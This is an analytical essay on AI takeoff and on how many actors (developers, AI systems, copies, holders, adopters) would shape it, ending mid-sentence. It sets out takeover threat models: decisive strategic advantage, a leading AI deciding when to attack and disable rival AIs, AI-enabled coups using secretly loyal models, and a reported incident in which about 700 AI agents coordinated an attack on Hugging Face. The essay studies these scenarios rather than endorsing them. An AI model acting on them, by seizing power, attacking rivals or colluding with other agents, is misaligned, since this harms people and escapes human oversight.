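# How many actors shape an AI takeoff: one developer, a few rivals or wide diffusion

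## What the number of actors counts

In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), takeoff means the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. People who try to predict this period tend to tell one of two stories. In the first, a single developer gets its AI systems to do the research that produces better AI systems, a feedback loop usually called recursive self-improvement, and soon nobody outside can catch up. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, keeps such a company near the centre of its plot. In the second, thousands of firms, several states and many users build, copy, buy and steal AI, and none of them is ever far ahead.

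Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, compared two accounts of AI takeoff. He attributed the first, in which a single project builds a single AI, to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Critics of that account, in his paraphrase, expect something more like the Industrial Revolution, with growth spread among many projects, technology moving between them through trade and theft, and coalitions forming to counterbalance the leader.

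This looks like a disagreement about a number, one against many. Often, though, the two sides are counting different things.

### Five counts

An actor is a person, company, state or AI system that makes its own choices and can affect the outcome. The question "how many actors?" can't be answered without specifying which kind is meant. People debating it conflate at least five counts: frontier developers, AI systems with different goals, running copies of one system, holders of a capability, and adopters.

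Frontier developers are organisations that train AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. People who talk about an AI race usually mean these developers. Their number depends on what counts as a separate actor, since companies operate inside states. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, touched on this in the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post about Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He thought that a firm that came to dominate the economy was more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to start stealing the world's resources without serious repercussions. If a government took over three rival laboratories, the number of independent developers would drop from three to one without any change in the technology.

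Some writers count AI systems rather than companies. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in a draft paper on what they call the polarity problem, ask how many artificial superintelligences will shape the future. The contestants in their models are AI systems that plan, seek power and act by themselves, not the firms that built them. Two systems count as separate if they have different goals, so one company could own both. Two companies could also own what amounts to one system, if the second had stolen the first one's model.

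A developer can run as many copies of a trained model as it has chips for, but the copies don't count as independent actors. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein offer a thought experiment in which each new AI has a ten per cent chance of sharing humanity's values. They tentatively prefer a large population of AIs, about a tenth of which will share those values, to a single superintelligence that either will or won't, because the population would include some advocates for humanity. They allow that the population might also fight, with humans as the civilian casualties. The comparison works only if each AI is a separate draw. With ten separate draws, the chance that at least one system shares human values is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. With ten copies of one model, or a million, it is still ten per cent. This is a case of correlated failure, in which several systems fail for a shared cause, so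 their number gives less protection than it seems to. Models that different companies train on similar data by similar methods presumably fall somewhere in between.

Holders of a capability are the actors who can run an AI of a given strength without asking its maker. They may have trained the AI themselves, or they may have bought, stolen or downloaded its trained parameters. Downloading is possible when the developer publishes the parameters so that anyone with enough computing power can run the model (an open-weight model). Most customers buy access to a model, not the model itself. A firm that reaches a model over the internet has the capability only while the developer keeps serving it, whereas a firm with the parameters on its own machines keeps the capability, because the developer cannot recall those copies. Capability diffusion is growth in the number of builders and holders of AI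 of a given strength.

Adopters are the firms, states and people that use AI, regardless of who built it or runs it. Adoption is the spread of that use, and it can be very wide even when there is no capability diffusion.

### The same event under different counts

The number of adopters of an AI system can be very different from the number of producers. ChatGPT, the chatbot made by the company OpenAI, reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a survey of forecasting research published by the American think tank RAND. The service had spread to users about as fast as any software product ever has, but OpenAI was still its only producer and could have switched it off.

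The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, involved one developer, OpenAI, but hundreds of agents, which are running copies of a model that each work on a task by themselves. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of the evaluation organisation METR and a colleague from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents from a single OpenAI test had been in contact with one another and that about 700 of them joined the attack. These totals are approximate because the investigators relied on records from OpenAI that missed a small part of the activity.

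The number of actors in the attack on Hugging Face depends on what is counted. Hindustan Times' *Over 700 AI agents exchanged thousands of messages in Hugging Face hack* (2026) counts agents in its headline. That count, about 700, shows how much work was going on at once and how many processes somebody had to stop. Only one company has to answer for the attack, and perhaps a few trained systems were involved, since OpenAI's test used several models. The number of different goals is the hardest to state, because the agents had different tasks and still worked together. An account of the attack could accurately describe either a single developer or hundreds of agents.

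Forecasts need the same care. Someone who cites a billion users as evidence that AI has too many actors for any of them to dominate is counting adopters, but that conclusion depends on the number of holders or developers. Similarly, knowing that one company trained a model tells us the number of developers, but not how many other actors have since obtained the model or how many copies are running with nobody watching them closely.

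### Leads, advantage and polarity

A lead is the time between one developer reaching a capability and the next developer reaching it. The same gap is the second developer's lag. Researchers have tried to measure leads in frontier AI, mostly in months. However, a lead does not by itself give a developer power over anyone.

Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a superiority, in technology and in other respects, large enough for the project or faction holding it to achieve "complete world domination". The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds two qualifications. First, the advantage is relative to its setting, so a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Second, domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction, because a dominant actor may need to be safe from existing and future attacks,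 while an actor that can only destroy does not. Many actors could therefore be able to cause a catastrophe while none holds a decisive strategic advantage. Someone concerned mainly with catastrophe and someone concerned mainly with domination may then correctly count different numbers of actors in the same world.

The size of the actor also matters. One commenter in Grace's reading group proposed the United States in 1945 as a near case of decisive advantage, because it alone had atomic bombs. Another doubted it, since the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of a large part of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. Grace noted that the United States was already a large fraction of the world, and that a small group would have found it hard to dominate by the same route. The scientists who built the bomb had the technology before anyone else, and it did not give them that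 kind of power. Anyone who argues that a laboratory will decide the outcome because it is ahead has to explain why having advanced AI would put it in a different position from those scientists.

An outcome is unipolar if one actor holds decisive power after takeoff, and multipolar if several do. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein apply these words to AI systems, while other writers apply them to companies or states, so here too one has to say who is being counted. Both words describe the outcome of a takeoff, whereas the number of frontier developers describes its starting conditions, and it is rather easy to confuse the two. Five developers might enter a takeoff and only one end up in control, or a single developer might have its model stolen halfway through, leaving a dozen actors with copies.

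### Why speed is a separate question

Much of the older argument was about whether takeoff would be fast or slow. Those words have at least two meanings, which Sarma and colleagues set out. Bostrom defines them by the time it takes to get from human-level to superintelligent AI. He calls decades to centuries slow, months to years moderate, and minutes to days fast. Christiano defines them by economic growth, and calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles within one year. That would be far faster than any growth in recorded economic history, so the word "slow" misleads people who don't know his definition.

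Sarma and colleagues distinguish the dispute about takeoff from a dispute about diffusion, calling the two "related but distinct". (Language models drafted most of their text, under the direction and checking of RAND staff, but the distinction is a standard one.) They use takeoff to mean how quickly capabilities improve, and diffusion to mean how quickly capabilities that somebody has already achieved transform the economy. Diffusion in this sense is closer to what the previous pages called adoption than to the spread of the capability itself. Capabilities might improve rapidly inside a few laboratories while the economy hardly changes. Outsiders would then see little of what was happening until the developers decided to deploy, and there would be a wide internal gap, which is the difference between the best model a developer uses inside the company and the best it has released. Or capabilities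 might improve slowly while firms adopt each improvement at once, and the economy would change a great deal without any sudden advance in the laboratories. Sarma and colleagues also cite work that classifies possible futures by centralisation of ownership and takeoff speed as separate dimensions.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give the separation a sharper form. Suppose two AI systems go through takeoff one after the other, and the leader wants to disable the follower. (In their usage takeoff ends when a system is acting on its own and can plan and carry out an attack or a defence, which may be well short of superintelligence.) Let takeoff last a time T for both. The leader then needs a time A to attack, the follower needs a time D to defend itself, and the follower starts with a lag L. The earliest attack comes at T + A and the earliest defence at L + T + D. The outcome is unipolar if the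 attack comes first:

T + A < L + T + D, which is the same as A < L + D.

T appears on both sides and cancels, so in this model the number of survivors is the same whether takeoff lasts ten years or ten days. For example, if the follower is two days behind and needs three days to defend itself, and the attack takes ten days to prepare, both systems survive even a very fast takeoff.

That result holds the lag and the attack time fixed, but takeoff speed would probably change them. Writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra measures that speed by how many years of progress in physical technology, at the old human pace, would fit into one calendar year once AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers. On what she calls the classic fast view, AI first improves itself for some months with little effect on the physical world, and then produces centuries'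 worth of technology in months, weeks or days. On the slow view, the feedback loop has to wait until machines also automate the physical side of AI production, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within a few years. She suspects that many sceptics expect research to speed up modestly or continue at its present pace.

Cotra's measure converts a lead in time into a lead in technology. If AI yields one year of progress per calendar year, a developer six months ahead has technology six months better than its rival's. At a hundred years of progress per year, the same lead amounts to fifty years of progress, and at a thousand it amounts to five hundred. Cotra thinks a six-month lead would probably be decisive if it translated into a lead of centuries in weapons technology. In the inequality, superior weapons would reduce A, while L stayed at six months. Christiano, who expects many actors,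 had made a similar argument in Grace's reading group. He thought very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they took most of the world by surprise, but he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional without rapid change.

People who expect a fast takeoff tend, with good reason, to expect one winner, and people who expect a slow one tend to expect many, but this is only a tendency. Kokotajlo's 2019 essay argued, by analogy with historical cases, that a soft takeoff could also end with one faction on top. He later conceded in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that one of its key arguments was importantly flawed, and offered an improved version, so the case needs more support than he first gave it. He defined "soft" as roughly like the Industrial Revolution, but ten to a hundred times faster. If the Industrial Revolution took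 a century, a soft takeoff would take between one and ten years, so even one with many actors could be over before a government had completed a single long-term plan.

Even if forecasters agreed on the speed of takeoff, they could still disagree about the number of actors, and so about whether to choose the company story or the economy story. Do scenarios built around a single developer give too little weight to its rivals, the states that govern them and everyone else who can get the technology? And where do accounts of wide diffusion mistake many users for many actors who could change the result?

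## The case that one developer or one system decides the outcome

People who expect a single winner usually rely on five claims: AI systems will take over AI research, the better systems they produce will speed it up further, the first developer to get this far will pull away from the others, its lead will become large enough for it to dominate the world, and nobody will stop it in time. Each claim matters only if the ones before it are true, so the conclusion can be much less likely than any single step. If each claim has an 80 per cent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are true is about 33 per cent (0.8⁵).

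People who make this argument have different winners in mind. Bostrom means a project or faction. Yudkowsky mostly means the AI system itself, which may not do what its developer wants. Some more recent writers worry about a few people in charge of a company or government. The first three claims are much the same for all these actors, but the last two differ a good deal.

### Research that feeds on itself

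The mathematician I. J. Good set out the first two claims in 1965. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, he imagined a machine that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He did not say there how many developers would build such machines, and his argument is consistent with a dozen laboratories doing so in the same year.

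Yudkowsky added the claim that the explosion would be local. In late 2008 he defended it in a long exchange of blog posts with the economist Robin Hanson, who expected gradual change across the whole economy. The posts were later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to isolate the quantity on which the disagreement depended. He called it the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much further improvement each improvement produces when an AI uses its intelligence to improve itself.

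He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each fission led on average to 1.0006 further ones, a number physicists call k, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. The doubling was that slow only because 0.6 per cent of the neutrons come out with a delay. If the immediate, or "prompt", neutrons alone had given the same k, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky describes three cases for AI. With k below one, self-improvement dies out. With k slightly above one, AI speeds up growth gradually, as part of the world economy. With a prompt k well above one, a system can improve itself repeatedly within a short time, for instance by rewriting its own software, before anyone has to build a new chip factory.

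Yudkowsky cited human evolution as evidence that k might be large. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step before it, so better minds had apparently not become exponentially harder to produce. He called this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified" and treated the size of k as an open problem. That seems right, because evolution is a poor guide to how a company with a limited number of chips would progress. He also thought that Good's threshold for starting the process was too high. Natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight, so an AI well short of the best human computer scientists might be able to start it.

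Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, stated the condition more exactly in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They considered software progress alone, on a fixed stock of chips, and defined r as the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort behind it doubles. Once AI systems do all the research, better software means more AI researchers on the same chips, so the effort per year grows in proportion to the software's efficiency. Each doubling of total effort then takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. If r is 1.5, that factor is 0.71 and the doublings speed up, but if r is 0.5, the factor is 1.41 and they slow down, even though AIs are doing all the work.

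The usual objection is that experiments need computing power. With a fixed stock of chips, twice as many AI researchers won't do twice as much useful research, because they have to share the same machines. Suppose that doubling their number multiplies research output by only 2^a, where a is less than one. Progress then accelerates only if r × a is greater than one. If r is 1.5, progress would accelerate if experiments were unlimited. But if a is 0.5, the product is 0.75, and each doubling takes about 19 per cent longer than the last.

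Scott Alexander, who helped to write *AI 2027*, answers this objection in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. He argues that about half of AI progress since 2020 has come from better algorithms, so if algorithmic progress went ten times as fast with the same number of chips, AI as a whole would still improve five times as fast. Sceptics reply that algorithmic research itself depends on experiments, which need chips. Alexander grants that this is partly right, but he thinks other gains are possible, for instance from running the same AI researchers at a higher speed. The team also surveyed human researchers, who mostly said that many AI helpers would speed up their work somewhat with the same computing power. He thinks these small gains compound, and that takeoff to superintelligence lasts about a year.

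The survey is weak evidence because the researchers were guessing about a situation none of them had been in. Even if "somewhat faster" is right, *a* could still be too small to keep the loop accelerating. The objection shows that *a* needs to be measured, not that it is small.

### What a lead is worth when progress speeds up

A second developer can have a feedback loop too, so the loop alone doesn't favour anyone. The case for a single winner depends on how the gap between the two developers changes.

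Suppose two developers follow the same path, with the second L months behind the first, and capability doubles every d months. The leader has always had L more months of doubling, so its capability is always 2^(L/d) times the follower's.

| Lead | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 3 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.06 | 1.26 | 2 |
| 3 months | 1.19 | 2 | 8 |
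| 12 months | 2 | 16 | 4,096 |

If AI capability doubles every year, a three-month lead makes the leader 19 per cent more capable, which customers might hardly notice. If it doubles every month, the same lead makes the leader eight times as capable, even though the follower hasn't slowed down. People who expect one winner therefore give little weight to the fact that the leading companies are only months apart.

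In a real takeoff the doubling time would shrink. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, contrasts ordinary exponential growth, in which capabilities might double every year, with a fast takeoff, in which they might double every month, then every week, then every day. In a milder case, the first doubling takes 12 months, the second 6, the third 3 and so on, with the follower again three months behind. The leader is 1.19 times as capable as the follower after 12 months, 1.41 times after 18 months, twice as capable after 21 months, and nearly five times after 23¼ months. All the doublings fit into 24 months, so in theory the ratio grows without limit as month 24 approaches, although some physical constraint would stop it first.

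When the leader reaches that limit and levels off, the follower reaches the same level three months later and the ratio between them falls back to one. The advantage is temporary unless the leader uses it to hold the follower back.

The significance of the ratio depends on what "capability" measures. If it means the number of AI researchers that a developer can run, a ratio of eight is a large advantage in research, but nobody knows how it converts into military or political power. The formula shows that a fixed lag can turn into a growing gap, but not how large the gap has to be for one developer to decide the outcome.

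Bostrom compared the length of the lead with the length of the takeoff. If projects are typically some months apart and takeoff lasts days or weeks, the first project completes its takeoff before the second begins. If takeoff lasts decades, several projects go through it together and none is likely to get far ahead. If it lasts months or years, either outcome is possible. An earlier model of Davidson's, which Alexander discusses in *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, falls in that middle range. In the model, AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and significantly superhuman AI follows within another year. Two developers three months apart would overlap for nearly all of that takeoff.

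Bostrom did not think this would save the follower. His model includes a point he calls the crossover, when the AI itself starts to supply most of the inputs to further growth in intelligence, as Grace explains in *Superintelligence 6*. Growth accelerates from there, and according to a 2020 summary of *Superintelligence* on the blog Productivity Readers, he believed that this raised the chance of a decisive strategic advantage even if takeoff was not fast. The shrinking doublings above show how that could happen. The leader is at most twice as capable as the follower for 21 of the 24 months, and most of the gap opens in the last three, so an outside observer who measured the race in its first year and a half would see two well-matched rivals.

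Yudkowsky takes this further, arguing that a competitor only seven days behind could be left far behind technologically if the leader's progress spiked near the end. In his extreme case, which he doesn't find plausible, someone discovers a trick that produces superintelligence five seconds later, and the runner-up is unlikely to find the same trick in that time. He argues that when returns are high enough, one system wins almost regardless of how many projects there are.

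### Whether the leader can keep its lead

This argument assumes that the follower has to repeat the leader's work at its own pace. Yudkowsky knew this assumption was the weak point. He observed that countries with more knowledge don't keep pulling further ahead of the rest, because knowledge crosses borders and a country that is catching up can import it easily. Hominids did pull away from chimpanzees, because no hominid genes reached the chimpanzees. The argument therefore depends on whether AI companies can acquire each other's knowledge, as countries do, or are as isolated from each other as separate species.

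He listed what would make them like species: a small number of leading projects that publish little, systems so different that an improvement to one is useless to the rest, and a first breakthrough that nobody else shares. He leaned towards this picture but conceded to Hanson that open-source chess programs had improved faster because their makers shared algorithms, and that the methods of AI developers might likewise converge and become easier to exchange.

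Another common objection is that one project can't out-invent the rest of the world combined. Yudkowsky replies that people combine their abilities poorly in large groups. In 1999 Garry Kasparov played chess over the internet against a World Team in which more than fifty thousand people took part at least once, with about five thousand voting on a typical move. Kasparov won after four months. Yudkowsky thinks the World Team would have done much better if, like AIs, its members had been able to copy their best player's skill instead of arguing in words. He later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussions, which, he admits, weakens the evidence considerably. The example also concerns an AI competing with human researchers, so it provides little evidence about a leader whose rivals have AIs that can copy skills just as easily.

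Kokotajlo argued that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage without an explosive takeoff. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* restates his argument. For most of human history, a thirty-year technological lead was probably not enough to dominate the world, but it was enough during and after the Industrial Revolution. He infers that the lead required shrinks in proportion as progress speeds up. If AI brings progress ten to a hundred times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, a lead of between about four months and three years would be enough. Leads of that length are reasonably common in technology. A project that started with such a lead and kept it for a few years would have a decisive strategic advantage. In 2019 he put the chance of some project or AI getting into that position at 30 per cent or more.

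The argument failed at the step about keeping the lead. Kokotajlo had confused two measures of the lead, the number of ideas that only the leader has and the time others need to catch up. If the leader has 100 ideas that the follower lacks, and the follower gains 100 ideas a year, the lead is one year. If research everywhere then speeds up tenfold, the follower gains 1,000 ideas a year, and the same 100 ideas give a lead of about five weeks. To stay a year ahead, the leader would need 1,000 ideas that the follower lacks.

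How bad this is for the leader depends on where its ideas come from. Kokotajlo compares projects that share none of their discoveries to identical cars accelerating one after the other up a slip road. The distance between the cars grows, but the second stays three seconds behind. If the leader makes only a tenth of its discoveries in-house and takes the rest from public research, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars. The lead then grows slightly in distance but shrinks dramatically in time.

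The formula for the capability ratio helps to locate the mistake. If public research speeds everyone up tenfold, L and d both fall to a tenth of their previous values, and 2^(L/d) doesn't change. The ratio grows only if d falls while L stays the same, so the leader's acceleration must come from work that its rivals can't use. Kokotajlo has since said he thinks it would probably be enough for one corporation to be doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. He gives no calculation for the figure, but one corporation's share of research is at least the right kind of quantity to ask about.

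In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Max Harms calls it "very wrong" to portray one front-runner with competitors three or more months behind. Private work gets out when researchers change employers, talk at parties or publish results, and when spies steal it. Harms calls these slipstream effects and expects them to persist. He wrote that OpenAI used to be the clear front-runner and no longer was. He also notes that the *AI 2027* team instead expects the leader's advantage to compound, because whoever has the best model can use it to build the next one.

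Kokotajlo responds that leaks take time. An AI that speeds up research a hundredfold won't make employees defect, or spies recruit them, a hundred times as often, so more information should stay secret during a fast takeoff than during the Industrial Revolution. After correcting his mistake, he still thought this made a decisive advantage more likely than in the past, but he was unsure whether it was enough to offset shrinking leads.

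In reply to the 2019 essay, Christiano also objected that a company needs chips, energy, data and money from the rest of the economy, so once AI is very valuable, projects that trade will grow much faster than a project that keeps everything in-house. One answer is that a company can sell the use of its AI without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. This only partly protects the company's lead, because if it sells access to its best AI, its competitors' researchers can use it too.

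Alexander doubts that open-weight models, another route by which others might catch up, would check the leader. In 2025 he estimated that the leading companies' AIs were a year or two ahead of the best open-weight models, and in his scenario the whole intelligence explosion takes a year or two. When the companies' systems pass human level, anyone relying on open models has something only slightly better than the best AI of 2025. The argument depends on that lag and on a short takeoff. If takeoff lasted five years, open models would begin to go through it before the leaders had finished.

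### From a lead to domination

If one developer does get far ahead, it still has to turn better software into power over people who have armies. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, an essay on the rivalry between the United States and China, lists this step as a premise that needs its own defence. The essay's premise is only that AI could give a decisive strategic advantage to a state that is already a superpower, and a company starts with much less.

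The most conventional route is industrial. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* essays, Leopold Aschenbrenner imagines robots building robot factories, economic growth of tens of per cent a year, and a leading side that can build millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. He expects that the armed forces of countries without superintelligence would be hopelessly outclassed within years.

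Sceptics' main objection is that factories take time to build. Alexander points to Willow Run, the bomber plant that Ford built for the American government in the Second World War. Three years after the original request, it was producing a bomber every hour. *AI 2027* assumes that superintelligent planners with unlimited money and political support could complete a comparable conversion in one year, though Alexander says he is sceptical of this himself.

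If the leader needs only a year to build its factories and has a lead of three months, the follower would have its own superintelligence nine months before those factories were ready. When they were ready, the follower could be three months from finishing its own. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's terms, the attack time A is twelve months and the lag L is three, so the leader wins only if the follower needs more than nine months to prepare a defence. Domination by industry therefore requires a much longer lead than domination by some quicker means.

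Yudkowsky suggested a quicker means in 2013. In his scenario, an AI works out how to predict protein structures, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, some of them within seventy-two hours, and uses the results to build molecular machinery. In 2020 a specialised system, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, made a major advance in predicting protein structures, and the company published its code the following year. No takeoff followed, and biologists around the world could use the tool. This shows that a capability Yudkowsky placed near the end of an intelligence explosion could arrive early, on its own, and then spread. It doesn't refute his scenario, because AlphaFold predicts structures but doesn't design molecular factories.

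Other fast routes use computer networks or persuasion, which need little hardware. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* offers four useful questions about any route: what materials it needs, how long the actor must control the superintelligence, which actors could use the route, and how others could counter it. A nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium and a bioweapon needs a laboratory, but a cyberweapon needs only a computer. A rogue employee with a few hours of access to the superintelligence could perhaps use a cyberweapon. It is much less clear that a cyberattack alone would let anyone dominate the world rather than greatly damage it.

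Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think such analysis underrates the opponent. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is about AI systems whose goals conflict with ours. According to its blurb, which a San Diego book club reproduced, if we fought a superintelligence, "the contest wouldn't even be close". Steven Adler's review explains why the first such system matters so much to them. Engineers can pay for another attempt after a failed spacecraft landing, but failing to control superintelligence could kill everyone.

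This version counts AI systems, so it can be true even if there are many developers. Ten companies might be weeks apart, and one of them would still be first to build a system that could defeat everybody. But *Soft-hard takeoff*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, reconstructs Christiano's view that the runners-up would have AI almost as capable as the leader's and could fight back fairly effectively. This reply is strong if the runners-up control their systems, but weaker if those systems share the leading system's flaws, because they might then join the attack or stand aside.

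### When a few people use the lead

People could also use AI to seize power, and they would not have to defeat the world to do it. Christiano agrees that a major state might pull ahead of others but doubts that a company could. In his review, Kokotajlo replies that he imagines a corporation gaining control of the US government through lobbying and activism, with better technology than anyone else has and perhaps some foul play, rather than going to war with the United States. He usually imagines this happening after the corporation's own AIs have taken it over.

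*AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), examines the case in which humans stay in charge of the AI. Someone who seizes power today needs soldiers, officials and many others to cooperate, and they can refuse. If AI systems can do those people's jobs, their refusal no longer protects against a coup. The paper describes three dangers. A leader might replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to him personally. Someone at an AI developer might give systems a secret loyalty, and those systems could pass it on to later systems they help build. Or a small group might have exclusive access to AI that is very good at tasks a coup requires, such as planning, hacking and designing weapons.

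Only the third danger, exclusive access, depends directly on one developer having a lead. It disappears once a rival offers something similar to other people, so the paper recommends that developers share powerful capabilities with several parties who can check one another. Openly loyal AI soldiers are dangerous even if five companies sell equally good ones, because the danger depends on whom the soldiers obey. A secret loyalty in one company's model could be enough to let someone seize power if the government had bought that model for its armed forces. So a world with many frontier developers could still end up with one ruler in each of several countries, or with one faction in charge of the strongest state.

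A human-led takeover requires less of the AI but more of the conspirators, who have to get past audits, colleagues and the courts before human staff have been fully replaced. If they give the AI a secret loyalty, it also has to survive testing. How much these obstacles protect against a takeover depends largely on how early people start to look for such a plan.

### Whether anyone would intervene

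Outsiders can't stop a takeoff they don't know about. Alexander expects companies in the middle of an intelligence explosion to release few new models, because they would rather use their computing power for further research. The gap between their internal models and the public ones would then be widest when other actors most needed to know what was happening. He concludes that laws and mass campaigns would come too late, and that safety would depend on company insiders: the leadership, the alignment team and ordinary employees who might object.

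Yudkowsky estimates that governments need weeks or months to respond and individuals need minutes or seconds, and he asks at what stage an AI would act too quickly for each. Learning about a programme doesn't guarantee a quick response. After a defector revealed the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons work in 1989, more than a year passed before foreign inspectors visited the sites. A ten-year takeoff would leave time for several such delays, but a one-year takeoff might not leave time for any.

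Harms disagrees about the secrecy. He thinks people in the industry love to talk about their successes, and that companies have to release models to attract staff and investors. In his account, the existence of each new generation would be an open secret, and competitors would be less than two months behind. But he doubts that publicity would lead to intervention, because he expects most of the public and most politicians to keep finding reasons why the technology doesn't matter.

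If a government seized the leading company, as Christiano expected, it would acquire the company's lead, and the outcome could still be unipolar with a state as the winner. Foreign governments would gain nothing from the seizure. Alexander compares them to a country that hears its enemy will have nuclear weapons next year. If China learned that the United States would reach superintelligence three months before it did, it could give up, attack American data centres or try to strike a deal, and it would have to choose before the United States got there.

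## The case that a few close rivals decide it

People who expect a few close rivals to decide the outcome think that a handful of frontier developers, or the two or three states that govern them, will go through takeoff at nearly the same time, and that none of them will be able to ignore the others. They can accept that AI will speed up AI research, but they doubt that the leader's head start will be long enough for it to decide the outcome alone, or that everyone else will let that lead grow without responding.

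### Why the rivals might stay close

Frontier developers buy chips from a few suppliers, train on much of the same text and hire from the same pool of researchers, so they often make the same discovery within months of each other. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed a model that reasons at length before it answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable one, R1, in January 2025.

The gaps also tend to shrink as the number of developers rises, a point that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein take from Bostrom. Suppose each developer reaches some threshold at a random time within the same twelve months. With N developers, the average gap between the first and the second is then 12/(N + 1) months. That is four months with two developers, two months with five and one month with eleven. Real developers don't reach thresholds at random times, and if capabilities grow in unpredictable jumps,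 the first to make a jump could be well ahead even when there are many developers.

Developing a technology at nearly the same time doesn't guarantee that several rivals end up with power. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on the same day in 1876. Bell got the patent, and his company dominated American telephony until its main patents expired in the 1890s. Anyone arguing that a few close rivals will decide an AI takeoff therefore also has to explain what those rivals can do to each other.

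### When a leading AI would attack

In the simplest version of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, the leading AI disables its rival for good if its attack time A is shorter than the rival's lag L plus the rival's defence time D. This version makes strong assumptions. There are only two systems, and each knows which is ahead. The leader always attacks and the follower always defends. A completed defence never fails, and there is only one round.

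Nobody knows A, L or D, so the model uses probabilities. In one of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's examples, if the unit is days, the attack takes 30 days on average, the follower is 15 days behind and its defence takes 3 days, with standard deviations of 3, 3 and 1. On average, the follower's defence is ready on day 18, 12 days before the attack. The standard deviation of that margin is √(3² + 3² + 1²), or about 4.4 days. The leader wins only if the margin is at least about 2.75 standard deviations below its average, which has a 0.3 per cent chance of happening. In their other example, the lag averages 60 days, the attack 6 and the defence 3, and the leader is almost certain to win.

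They suspect that the real situation favours the leader. An attacker on a computer network needs to find only one hole that the defender has missed, so with small budgets attack is usually easier than defence. With large budgets the defender may find nearly all the holes, and the advantage could reverse. For someone who expects a lag of months, and attacks and defences that take days, they put the leader's chance of winning at 92 per cent or more, though that figure illustrates the method and isn't an estimate from data.

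In another of their examples, A is 100, D is 50 and L is 51, so the leader wins by one day. If a chip shortage makes both systems take 50 per cent longer, the attack takes 150 days, the defence is ready on day 126, and both projects survive. Faster systems shorten A and D but don't change how far apart the projects started, so the lag matters more. The outcome therefore depends partly on how fast the systems act after takeoff.

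In the next version the leader chooses whether to attack. It compares three outcomes: attacking and winning, attacking and failing, and leaving the rival alone. Let G be what it would gain by winning, compared with leaving the rival alone, and C what it would lose by failing. If it expects to win with probability p, it attacks when

p × G > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as C/G < p/(1 − p).

With p at 0.92, the leader would hold back only if it stood to lose more than 11.5 times as much from a failed attack as it would gain from victory. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think victory would be worth far more to an AI than coexistence, and failure would usually be only somewhat worse than coexistence. They therefore expect leaders to attack unless the penalty for failure is substantial.

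Under the same inequality, a higher C, a lower G or a lower p could keep several powers in place. C rises if the rivals trade with each other or can retaliate, because a failed attacker then has more to lose. G falls if the AI can mostly satisfy its goals without dominating anyone. And p falls as rivals are added. If the leader has a 92 per cent chance against each of four rivals, and the chances are independent, it has a 72 per cent chance of beating all four, and a loss from failure 2.5 times as large as the gain would deter it. But if the four run similar systems with the same weakness, one attack may work on all of them, and p stays close to 92 per cent.

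Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore favour a varied population of AIs, but they think developers would find it harder to make very different systems safe with one method. They also doubt that more projects would be safer overall, and adding projects makes it harder for humanity to agree not to build such systems at all.

Uncertainty about who is ahead also discourages attack. Suppose a system knows that it and its rival are six months apart, but thinks it equally likely to be ahead or behind. Each needs two months to build an attack (A) and one month to build a defence (D). If the system is ahead, its attack is ready at month two and its rival's defence at month seven. If it is behind, its attack is ready at month eight, and its rival has had a defence since month one. Attacking therefore gives it at most a 50% chance of winning, and if it is behind and its rival is also attacking, it has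 no defence.

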